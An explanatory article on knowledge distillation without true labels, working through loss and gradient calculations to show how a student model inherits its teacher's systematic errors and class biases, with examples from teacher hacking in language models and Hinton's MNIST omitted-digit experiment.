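# How a model distilled without true labels inherits its teacher's errors and class biases

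## What does it mean to distil a model without true labels?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and is too large to run on a phone or too expensive to run for millions of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators used a similar method in 2006 to compress large groups of models into single networks. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and the form that most later work uses, in which the student can learn from both the teacher's outputs and the correct answers, or true labels. Without true labels, the student learns which answer belongs to which input only from the teacher, and nothing in its training shows which of the teacher's answers are wrong.

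### From scores to a loss

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

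Take a photograph of a fox and a classifier with three classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher's logits | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Student's logits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

The teacher puts dog first, which is wrong. The student, partway through its training, happens to put fox first.

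Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how far a prediction is from its target. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which multiplies each target probability by the logarithm of the predicted one, sums the results, and changes the sign. When the target is the true label, only the fox term is nonzero, so the student's loss is −ln 0.576 = 0.551. The loss is 1.307 when the teacher's probabilities are the target instead.

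Of that 1.307, 0.832 is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. It would remain even if the student matched the teacher perfectly, because the teacher's probabilities are spread over several classes. The remaining 0.474 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, Σ pᵢ (ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, and papers use either.

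If training reduces the KL divergence on this photograph to zero, the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The student then classifies the photograph worse than before, because dog becomes its most probable class and its loss against the true label rises from 0.551 to 1.408.

### Soft labels, temperature and the two-term loss

A soft label is the teacher's full row of probabilities, while a hard label names a single class. Hard labels can come from the data ("fox") or from the teacher's top choice ("dog"). The two look the same in a training file, so it is important to specify the source.

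Hinton and colleagues preferred soft labels because the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and a student can learn from that ratio. The trouble is that a confident teacher may give one wrong class a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion, and numbers that small barely move the cross-entropy. The remedy is to divide the logits vᵢ by a temperature T before the softmax:

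pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 4 the teacher's probabilities for the fox flatten to 0.254, 0.419 and 0.327. Dog still has the highest probability, as it would at any temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Raising the temperature therefore softens a wrong label but doesn't correct it. The student uses the same T as the teacher during training and T = 1 afterwards.

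The complete loss has two terms:

Loss = (1 − α) × true-label loss + α × teacher loss

The true-label loss is the cross-entropy between the true label and the student's probabilities at T = 1. The teacher loss is T² times the cross-entropy between the teacher's soft label and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T. The teacher weight α ranges from 0 to 1, and Hinton and colleagues advised giving the true-label loss much less weight than the teacher loss.

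Notation varies, and it is easy to read a result backwards. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, put α on the teacher's side, as above, as do Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*. But Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, put it on the true-label term, so their α = 0 is α = 1 here. (The KL formula they print also has its sign reversed.)

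The T² factor keeps the balance between the two terms steady when T changes. Training depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits. For the cross-entropy with the soft label, the gradient is (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ). Raising T shrinks the 1/T factor, and it also shrinks the difference by roughly the same proportion, because flattening both distributions brings them closer together. For the dog logit at T = 1, the gradient is 0.212 − 0.665 = −0.453. At T = 4 the difference shrinks to −0.115, and dividing by 4 leaves −0.029, roughly a sixteenth of the original gradient. Multiplying by T² = 16 brings it back to −0.459. Without the factor, a developer who raised the temperature from 1 to 4 would also cut the teacher's influence about sixteenfold, whatever the value of α.

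When the temperature T is very high and each model's logits are centred on zero, the gradient approaches (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where zᵢ is the student's logit, vᵢ is the teacher's, and N is the number of classes. Distillation then amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, which is how Caruana's group had trained their small networks.

### Pure distillation and the model to compare it with

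Pure distillation is training with α = 1. The true-label term vanishes, and T² only rescales the whole loss, since there is no second term to balance. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "pure distillation" for language models and denotes the teacher weight by λ. A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and the true label at each position is the token that comes next in the text. Pure distillation replaces that label with the teacher's distribution over next tokens as the target.

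"Pure" distillation means only that the student's loss uses no true labels. The teacher has normally been trained on true labels, so the student still learns from them indirectly, along with the teacher's errors. True labels can also influence the choice of training settings. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) leave them out of the loss but choose learning rates and other settings by accuracy on a labelled validation set.

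The natural comparison for a distilled student is the fine-tuned model, which is the same student trained on true labels alone (α = 0). Lukasik and colleagues call it the one-hot student, because a true label written as a row of numbers has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou call it the non-distilled student. Fine-tuning strictly means further training of an already trained model, but many of these baselines start from random weights. Beyer and colleagues train one baseline from pretrained weights and one from random weights. A comparison isolates the effect of the labels only if both students start from the same weights and train equally long on the same inputs.

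### Why the true labels may be missing

Sometimes nobody has labelled the data, because photographs and sentences are easy to collect but slow to label. The teacher can still produce a target for any input. Hinton and colleagues noted that the transfer set, the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher, could consist entirely of unlabelled examples. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, describe distillation on a large unlabelled pool as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which a small labelled set trains the teacher and the teacher labels the rest.

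Large language models have made distillation without true labels common. A developer prompts one to label a set of texts, then trains a small classifier on the answers. Each answer is often just a class name, so the student gets the teacher's hard label but not its probabilities. According to *DALL* (2026), people in such projects increasingly check and correct machine-made labels rather than write their own, while fully automatic labels are often unreliable or inconsistent compared with human ones. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proposes an intermediate approach in which the language model lists several candidate labels for each text and the small student must identify the true one. If no person corrects the labels, training on them is pure distillation, even if the developer thinks of it as ordinary training on a labelled dataset.

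In other cases the labels exist, but the developer leaves them out. Stanton and colleagues did so because they wanted to know how closely a student can match its teacher, and training on the labels too would have made the results harder to interpret. Busbridge and colleagues give much the same reason. Beyer and colleagues also have a practical reason. They treat distillation as matching the student's outputs to the teacher's on as many inputs as possible, and they create extra inputs by cropping images heavily and blending pairs of them. The original label may no longer fit an altered image, but the teacher's output on that image is still a valid target for a student meant to copy the teacher.

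### Three meanings of "bias"

This literature often uses the word "bias" in senses that have little to do with each other. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) sorts them into a taxonomy. Three of these senses matter for distillation.

Bias can mean systematic error, the part of a model's error that does not average out, and Menon and colleagues use it this way. If the same kind of teacher were trained many times on fresh samples of data, its bias would be the distance between its average prediction and the true class probabilities, and its variance would be the scatter of the individual predictions around that average.

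It can also mean unequal treatment of classes. Class-level bias is a systematic tendency to predict some classes too often or too rarely, or to be much less accurate on some than on others. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou use "class bias" for the differences in accuracy. Overall accuracy hides this kind of bias well, because it weights each class by how common it is: a model that fails on every example of a class making up 1% of the data loses one percentage point. (Public debate about bias mostly concerns groups of people, which may or may not line up with the classes a model predicts.)

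Bias can also mean the bias parameter, a number in the network. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the bias of class i. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives this parameter a separate entry and warns against confusing it with bias in the ethical sense. A badly set bias parameter can still produce a class-level bias by itself, because raising the dog class's constant by 1 multiplies the odds of dog against any other class by about 2.7 on every input.

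Hellström and colleagues also coined the term "inherited bias", which closely fits distillation, for bias that arises when one learned model's output becomes training data for another. Their example is a smile detector that works better for some ages than others and passes this bias on to any system that learns from its output.

### Truth, teacher and student

Menon and colleagues distinguish the true class probabilities p\*(x) for each input x, the teacher's estimate of them, pᵗ(x), and the student's prediction, q(x). For a clear photograph, p\*(x) puts all the probability on one class. A blurred photograph may have several plausible classes, and its true label in the dataset is then a single draw from p\*(x). A developer would like to minimise the student's expected loss weighted by p\*, but pure distillation minimises the loss weighted by pᵗ.

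That gives two distances to keep apart. The imitation error is the student's distance from the teacher, for instance the average KL divergence between them. The true error is the student's distance from the truth, most simply the share of inputs on which its top class differs from the true label. Stanton and colleagues draw the same line with the words "fidelity" and "generalization". For top classes, the fox photograph can end in five ways:

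| Teacher | Student | Imitation error? | True error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Fox | No | No |
| Fox | Dog | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Dog | No | Yes |
| Dog | Fox | Yes | No |
| Dog | Cat | Yes | Yes |

The third row is a copied mistake, and the pure-distillation loss rewards it. The fourth is an escape, and the loss penalises it.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student predict the same top class, right or wrong. It limits how much their accuracies can differ, since the student can gain or lose accuracy only on inputs where they disagree. If a teacher is 90% accurate and its student agrees with it on 96% of inputs, the student's accuracy lies between 86% and 94%.

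High agreement between a student and its teacher does not prove copying, though. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are so often right. To control for this, the researchers distil another student from an independent teacher by the same procedure. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence.

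Averages can also hide the inputs on which teacher and student differ. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) therefore compares, for each input, the probabilities that the two models give to the teacher's top class. Neither this comparison nor the student's training uses the true class.

Anyone with access to the teacher can measure the imitation error on any inputs. Measuring the true error requires true labels for at least a test sample, and a developer who had none for training may have none for testing either.

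## Why does the student learn the teacher's mistakes?

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction set by the gradient of the loss. In pure distillation, which uses no true labels, the gradient on the student's logits depends only on the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Training therefore moves the student toward the teacher's answers in the same way whether they are right or wrong.

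### The gradient has no place for the true label

At T = 1, the cross-entropy between the teacher's soft label and the student's prediction is L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. The softmax makes ln qᵢ equal to zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the teacher's probabilities add up to one, so the loss becomes

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now differentiate with respect to zₖ, the student's logit for class k. The first term gives −pₖ. The second gives exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the student's own probability qₖ. So

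∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The true label appears nowhere in this expression. It can't enter the gradients deeper in the network either, because a weight affects the loss only through the logits. The loss is lowest, and the gradient is zero for every class, only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the student trains on the true label instead, the gradient has the same form, qₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

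Take another photograph of a fox. The teacher gives it dog 0.7, fox 0.2 and cat 0.1, while the half-trained student has it right.

| | Dog | Fox | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient from the teacher's soft label | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient from the true label | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Each logit moves in the direction opposite its gradient, so a negative gradient raises it. The teacher's soft label lowers the fox logit by the same amount that the true label would raise it.

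Suppose the transfer set also contains a photograph of a real dog, and both models give it the same scores they gave the fox. The gradients are again −0.4, +0.4 and 0, even though they improve the student's prediction for the dog and worsen it for the fox. A more confident mistake produces a larger gradient. If the teacher had given the fox photograph a score of 0.98 for dog, the gradient on the dog logit would have been −0.68. With the teacher's hard label ("dog"), it would have been −0.7, and the student would also have lost the information that fox was the teacher's second choice.

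Changing the temperature doesn't correct this, because dog remains the most probable class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that rescaling a classifier's temperature leaves its accuracy unchanged for the same reason. At T = 20, which Hinton and colleagues used in an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher's probabilities flatten to dog 0.351, fox 0.330 and cat 0.319. But a student that matches them has the same logit differences as the teacher, so its probabilities return to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1.

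A small student can't match the teacher everywhere, and it may by chance fail to copy the teacher's mistake on the fox photograph and give the right answer. But the loss doesn't favor a mismatch there over one on the dog. Hinton and colleagues found that it helps when a student deviates from the teacher towards the correct answer, and they used a true-label term to push it in that direction.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers tested this mechanism by deliberately teaching a model a mistake. They trained a teacher to predict a small collection of Shakespeare's text one character at a time, but to write "tha" where the text has "the". They then distilled students from it and compared them with controls that never received this teacher's signal. The mistake passed to the students. The experiment used teacher weights of 0.1, 0.5 and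 0.9, so the loss also included true labels, and the result does not come from pure distillation. If anything, pure distillation should make the transfer easier, because it removes the only term that penalizes "tha".

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The student would have no way to avoid the teacher's mistakes if it learned from each photograph in isolation, but it learns from many inputs at once and often can't treat each one separately.

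If 100 photographs of foxes are so alike that the student gives them all the same probabilities, their gradients sum to zero when those probabilities equal the average of the teacher's targets. A teacher that supplies hard labels might label 30 of the foxes as dogs, for no consistent reason, which makes the average target 0.7 fox and 0.3 dog. The student then predicts "fox" for all 100, so it doesn't repeat the teacher's 30 mistakes.

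This works better with more inputs. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 labels is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong less than once in 50,000 times. It works badly when the teacher is nearly guessing. With a 49% error rate, the majority of 101 labels is still wrong about 42% of the time. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) cites two earlier analyses of simple classifiers, by Das and Sanghavi and by Jeong and Chung, in which a student trained only on the teacher's soft labels can tolerate more label noise than the teacher.

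Suppose the teacher labels a fox as a dog whenever there is snow on the ground. The average target over 100 photographs of foxes in snow is "dog", and adding another thousand only makes the student's estimate of that wrong target more precise. These errors are systematic because they depend on something in the input, and a student that can recognise snow will learn them in the same way it learns the teacher's correct labels.

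Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on the student. An error is random here if it has no pattern the student can pick up. A network large enough to memorise individual photographs can, after enough passes through the data, fit the 30 random mistakes one by one. A network too small to represent snow may treat snowy foxes like all the others and fail to learn the teacher's systematic mistake. A larger student can therefore copy more of the teacher's mistakes than a smaller one.

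Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, note that a teacher can remove noise from the data, which is how a student trained on its outputs sometimes does better than one trained on the original data. But a teacher with a systematic bias passes it on, and they prove that in some settings direct imitation then leaves the student with a constant error however large the sample. Many kinds of model have such a bias built in. Decision trees favour sudden steps parallel to the input axes, while local smoothing methods tend to round off any sudden step. Yamamoto and Wainwright fitted three biased teachers to curves with one input variable: a short run of boosted trees, a heavily penalised smoother, and a neural network with 10 hidden units. The student was always a network with 128 hidden units, and it tended to reproduce the teacher's distortion, even when the teacher was the much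 smaller network.

Ridge regression has one such bias that can be calculated by hand. It fits a line but adds a penalty, λ times the squared slope, that pulls the slope towards zero. With one input feature of variance 1 and unlimited data, a true slope of 1 gives an estimated slope of 1/(1 + λ), so a teacher with λ = 0.25 learns a slope of 0.8. A student trained on the teacher's outputs with the same penalty learns 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. More data can't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. A student trained without the penalty learns 0.8, which reproduces the teacher's error exactly. Dang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Moniri and Hassani, covering many features, that a purely distilled student can't improve on a teacher whose penalty is too strong and may do worse.

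### When the teacher lacks part of the truth

In the ridge example, a student with the right settings might in principle undo some of the teacher's shrinkage, because the teacher's outputs still contain a weakened signal. The problem is worse when the outputs don't contain the signal at all, a case that Hara and Hino (2026) model mathematically in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*.

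The model has three networks. The true rule t₀ produces the correct answers, and the student s trains only on the outputs of the teacher t. Each network outputs a single number rather than class probabilities, and the loss is half the squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. Training therefore depends on t − s, much as it depends on pₖ − qₖ in a classifier.

The true rule, the teacher and the student are all soft committee machines, which are networks with one hidden layer that add together and scale the outputs of its units. A hidden unit responds to a few directions in the input, which Hara and Hino call factors. In the true rule, half of the units share the factor U₁ and the other half share U₂. Each unit also has a component of its own, and all of them share a third factor, U₃, with strength δ. The teacher has the same number of units and the same U₁ and U₂, but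 no U₃. It is roughly like a classifier that receives photographs only in black and white when the true classes depend partly on colour. Even if the student receives the photographs in colour, the teacher's outputs never vary with colour, so the student can't learn from them that colour matters.

Hara and Hino then ask what happens to the two errors as δ grows:

Imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

True error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

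E stands for the average over inputs. The imitation error doesn't change. The student's updates depend on t − s, and the teacher doesn't contain U₃, so δ appears in none of the equations that govern training. The student therefore follows the same path whether the missing factor is strong or absent.

The proof for the true error starts by expanding the square into ½E[t₀²] − E[t₀s] + ½E[s²]. The last term contains only the student, so it stays fixed. For the other two, Hara and Hino use a formula for the average product of two hidden units' outputs. If the units' inputs have variances V and W and covariance C, the average product is

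(2/π) arcsin( C / √((1 + V)(1 + W)) )

A stronger U₃ makes the units of the true rule vary more and more in step with one another, so E[t₀²] rises. The covariance C between a unit of the true rule and a unit of the student stays the same, because the student has no U₃. But the true unit's variance grows, so the fraction shrinks and E[t₀s] cannot rise. The true error therefore strictly increases with δ.

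The difference between the two errors is the gap, Δ. Writing t₀ − s as (t₀ − t) + (t − s) and squaring gives

Δ = true error − imitation error = ½ E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

The first term is the teacher's own error. The second corrects for any relation between what the teacher gets wrong and what the student fails to copy. When the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero, so the gap equals the teacher's error.

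The imitation error and the gap together distinguish a deficient teacher from a student that is too small for its teacher, which the true error alone may not do. If the imitation error is small and the gap is large, the teacher is deficient, and enlarging the student is unlikely to help much. Enlarging the student should help when the imitation error is large and the gap is small, because the student is then too small.

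Hara and Hino computed the imitation error and the true error for true rules with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. Against a 12-unit rule, the imitation error was about 0.34 for a one-unit student and about 0.09 for the larger students. With δ = 0.15 and a variance of 1 for a teacher unit's input, the gap between the two errors for this rule was about 0.27 and hardly depended on the student's size. A student with an imitation error of 0.09 would therefore have a true error of around 0.36, four times as large. The gap grows faster for more complex rules, at a rate roughly proportional to their number of units. Because U₃ is shared, its effects in different units reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

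The imitation error never changes in this model almost by construction, since the teacher stays fixed while the truth changes. A real teacher learns from true labels, so it would probably pick up visible features that correlate with the missing factor, and its outputs would then change with δ. The formula for the gap is more general because it holds for any three functions.

The gap can also be zero when the teacher is imperfect. At δ = 0, the teacher still differs from the true rule because the units' individual components are different in the two networks, but the gap is exactly zero. The simplified equations assume that the student never learns the teacher's individual components, so these act like random errors that the student doesn't copy. Without that assumption, the student could learn some of them, and the gap could be slightly positive.

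### Teacher hacking in language models

Computing the gap requires the truth, which for a language model means the correct probability of each next word. Nobody knows these probabilities for a good summary, so *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) used a third model to define them. This oracle was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with between 77 million and 800 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

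The oracle first wrote answers to prompts from a real dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned both the teacher and the student on them. They then distilled the teacher into the student on a much larger set of prompts, with 200,000 for the main task, summarising news articles. This stage was pure distillation, meaning the student learned only from the teacher's next-token probabilities. Throughout, the researchers measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out prompts.

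Teacher hacking occurs when a student moves closer to its teacher but further from the truth. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student does well on its training examples but stops getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. In teacher hacking, the student keeps getting closer to the teacher on new prompts too, so the problem is visible only when the student is compared with the oracle, which represents the truth.

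In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote a fixed set of answers, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on them for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. Both distances kept falling when the teacher wrote new answers for every batch, or when the student wrote them and the teacher only supplied the probabilities. Training on the fixed answers for only one to three epochs also did no harm.

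The pattern was broadly similar for translation and instruction following, and when two other measures of distance replaced the KL divergence. It was less clear for the smallest student, whose distance from the 800-million-parameter teacher also rose slightly. Tiapkin and colleagues attributed this rise to ordinary overfitting.

The harm from fixed data seems to depend on how varied the data are. The researchers kept the total number of answers constant but used half as many prompts with two answers each, or a fifth as many with five answers each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the distance to the oracle got worse. A developer tracking only the imitation error would have seen almost no sign that the less varied data were doing more damage. In translation, variety made little difference, perhaps because that dataset consists of short sentences and wasn't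 very varied to begin with. Keeping all the prompts and generating two or three answers for each improved both distances. So did mixing in text that the student wrote during training. With 10% of such batches, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and with 50% the problem disappeared.

The harm came from training repeatedly on the same sample of the teacher's answers. The teacher's errors alone don't explain it, because fresh answers from the same teacher didn't cause it. With fresh data, the student got closer to both the teacher and the oracle, at least for 50 epochs. One possible reason for the difference is that the distance to the teacher is averaged over the teacher's answers, while the distance to the oracle is averaged over the oracle's. A student can become very good at predicting the kind of answer it has seen repeatedly while getting worse on answers that the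 oracle would give and the teacher rarely does. The experiment didn't test this explanation or identify which of the teacher's imperfections the student had absorbed, so the measurements don't fully support the word "hacking".

Tiapkin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance to the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. With fixed data, that distance departed from the line at about the time the student's distance to the oracle began to rise.

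### Agreement through repetition

Letting the student write the text carries its own risk, because the student then influences the target it has to match. In the fox example, the teacher's probabilities are fixed because the photograph doesn't change. When the teacher is a language model, its probabilities for the next token depend on the text so far, which the student wrote.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that a student can end up close to its teacher in this way while writing nonsense. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve mathematics problems, with the much larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student wrote each solution, and the teacher's probabilities were its target at every token. The share of the student's outputs that contained repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One output repeated the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

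The loss didn't stop the student from looping because each repetition makes another one more predictable for the teacher as well as the student. Yu and colleagues took loops that the student had produced, varied the number of repetitions, and measured the KL divergence between the two models on the tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions cut it by a factor of 63. In one example, the models' top choices agreed on every token and the median divergence was 0.0004. When the models agree this closely, the gradient qₖ − pₖ is almost zero for every class, so the loss does little to push the student out of the loop.

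The researchers also tested whether the teacher, Qwen3-8B, would break the loop. They cut the student's text off 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. In 93% of cases, the teacher continued the same loop. So the teacher does have a mistake to pass on, but it appears only when the teacher is continuing the sort of text the student writes.

The student's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks stayed at 6.9% after distillation, compared with 36.6% for the teacher. Its average answer grew from 13,465 tokens to 22,395, and 65.5% of its answers lacked a final answer in the required format. In a separate run, Yu and colleagues trained the student only on the 60% of tokens where the two models already agreed most, and accuracy reached 7.2%. Training only on the 20% where the models disagreed most raised it to 14.6%.

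Tiapkin and colleagues found that student-written text prevented teacher hacking. Their result may differ from that of the mathematics experiment because of the task and the starting point. Their students had already trained on the oracle's answers and wrote summaries of at most 128 tokens, which left little room for a loop to develop. The student in the mathematics experiment was a base model without that training, and it wrote answers thousands of tokens long. The initial difference between teacher and student also seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues used the same method on two 1.5-billion-parameter models whose predictions already overlapped a good deal, the student's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 45.7%, and its answers became shorter.

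## Why does the student lean towards certain classes?

A student can misclassify many photographs and still match its teacher's overall tendency to predict dogs over foxes almost exactly. This is because training adjusts each class's bias parameter, the constant in its logit, until the student's average probability for the class equals the teacher's.

### The class-average constraint

Raising bₖ, the bias of class k, raises the logit zₖ by the same amount on every input. The gradient for bₖ is therefore the average of the logit gradients over the transfer set. In pure distillation at T = 1, each logit gradient is qₖ − pₖ, and the average is zero only when

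average of qₖ = average of pₖ

This has to hold for every class, and the true labels play no part in it.

Statisticians know the same result from logistic regression, a classifier with a last layer but no learned features beneath it. *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls it the "balance property" and notes that it holds when the model has no penalty on its parameters. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, credits the general version to Nelder and Wedderburn. Insurers care about it because it makes total predicted claims equal total observed claims. Wüthrich also points out that the result concerns only the fitting procedure, not where the data came from. The data could therefore be a teacher's outputs. *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same zero-gradient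 condition to neural networks with a softmax output.

Suppose the transfer set contains 500 foxes and 500 dogs, and the teacher's probability for dog averages 0.62. The student's must then average 0.62 too, so its dog probabilities sum to 620, although there are only 500 dogs. The student can distribute the excess differently from the teacher. If the teacher averages 0.84 on the real dogs and 0.40 on the foxes, the student might average 0.80 on the dogs and 0.44 on the foxes. But it can't match the true labels, because even if it gave every real dog a probability of 1, the foxes would still have to average 0.24.

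A small student also inherits this lean. If it couldn't tell any two photographs apart, it would set its dog bias ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 above its fox bias and give every photograph a 0.62 probability of being a dog. It would therefore classify all 1,000 photographs as dogs.

A similar rule applies to the last layer's weights. The gradient for the weight on feature hⱼ is the average of (qₖ − pₖ)hⱼ. If a feature is 1 for photographs with snow and 0 for the rest, a zero gradient means that the student's and teacher's average class probabilities also match within the snowy photographs, so a student that can recognise snow copies the teacher's mistakes there.

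The student's average equals the teacher's exactly only if nothing penalises the bias parameter and training continues until the gradient is zero. With a penalty of (c/2)bₖ², the student's average falls short of the teacher's by c·bₖ, which is 0.02 when c = 0.01 and bₖ = 2. Early stopping can also leave a gap. According to *Bias regularization in neural network models for general insurance pricing*, this is why neural networks, unlike simpler insurance models, often get the overall price level wrong. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) describes this problem as well known and corrects it by shifting the predictions to remove their average error on the training data.

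Temperature matters more, because the student's average probabilities match the teacher's at the training temperature, but the student makes its predictions at T = 1. Suppose the teacher's dog logit exceeds its fox logit by 6 for one photograph and by 0 for another, and the student can't tell the two photographs apart. At T = 4, the teacher's probabilities for dog are 0.82 and 0.50, so the student learns their average, 0.66, for both. At T = 1, the teacher's average becomes 0.75, but the student's probability becomes 0.93. The student therefore leans towards dogs more than its teacher does, even though their averages matched exactly during training.

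The constraint also applies only to inputs in the transfer set. New photographs from the same source should give similar averages, but photographs with a different mix of animals may not.

### How picking the top class enlarges the skew

Users usually want one answer rather than a row of probabilities. The same 1,000 photographs might look like this to the teacher:

| Photographs | Real dogs | Real foxes | Teacher's probability for dog | Teacher's top class |
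|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clear dogs | 400 | 0 | 0.9 | Dog |
| 200 clear foxes | 0 | 200 | 0.1 | Fox |
| 400 unclear | 100 | 300 | 0.6 | Dog |

The teacher's average probability for dog is still 0.62, but its top class is dog for 800 photographs, because a photograph scored 60% dog and 40% fox counts entirely as a dog when only the top class is used. Half the animals are dogs, compared with 62% according to the teacher's probabilities and 80% according to its top classes. All 300 of its mistakes are foxes that it calls dogs.

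A student that matches the soft labels keeps the average probability for dog at 0.62 and gives the same 800 answers. If the developer stores only the teacher's hard labels, the student matches those instead, and its average probability for dog rises to 0.80. The training file then shows the same certainty for unclear photographs as for clear ones.

A skewed average doesn't always lead to mistakes. A teacher that gives every dog 0.79 and every fox 0.45 also averages 0.62, and it classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly. The number of mistakes depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, which the average alone can't show.

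### When the transfer set lacks a class

Even an excellent teacher can produce a skewed student if the transfer set has the wrong mix of classes. If the set has no foxes, a good teacher's average probability for fox is close to zero, and the student's must be too. The student could achieve this by learning what foxes look like and finding none, or by just lowering its bias for the fox class. Lowering the bias does no harm on this set, but it can make the student miss foxes later.

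Hinton and colleagues ran this test in 2015 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images, and a student distilled on all ten digits made 74 errors. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set.

| Transfer set | Change to the biases | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
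| No 3s | 3 raised by 3.5 | 206, of which 133 on 3s | 109, of which 14 on 3s |
| Only 7s and 8s | 7 and 8 lowered by 7.6 | 47.3% | 13.2% |

The student that had never seen a 3 recognised 87% of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Adding 3.5 to its bias for that class, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33, raised this to 98.6%. So the student had mostly learned what a 3 looks like, and its errors on threes came mainly from a bias that was much too low. The change also increased errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95.

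The student trained only on 7s and 8s is a more extreme case. Answering only "7" or "8" would have made it wrong about 80% of the time, but it did better than that even before the correction. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 cut the odds of each against any other digit by a factor of about 2,000 and revealed most of its remaining knowledge.

Hinton and colleagues used true labels to choose both adjustments, picking those that gave the best result on the test images, so the corrected figures are slightly too good. The paper doesn't specify whether the students also trained on true labels in these two tests. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on the same work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean report that the student with 74 errors trained on both the teacher's soft labels and the true ones. They then turn to the missing digits without mentioning a change of method. If the method stayed the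 same, the true labels probably pushed the bias for 3 down further, because that transfer set had no 3s.

An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, used pure distillation, without true labels, at T = 20. The student recognised 91.9% of the test 3s. Raising its bias for 3 by 2.7 increased this to 97.8%, compared with 97.4% for the teacher. The low bias can therefore arise without true labels. But this is one run, and its teacher and optimiser differed from those in the original experiment, so the smaller initial gap doesn't show that true labels made the original gap worse.

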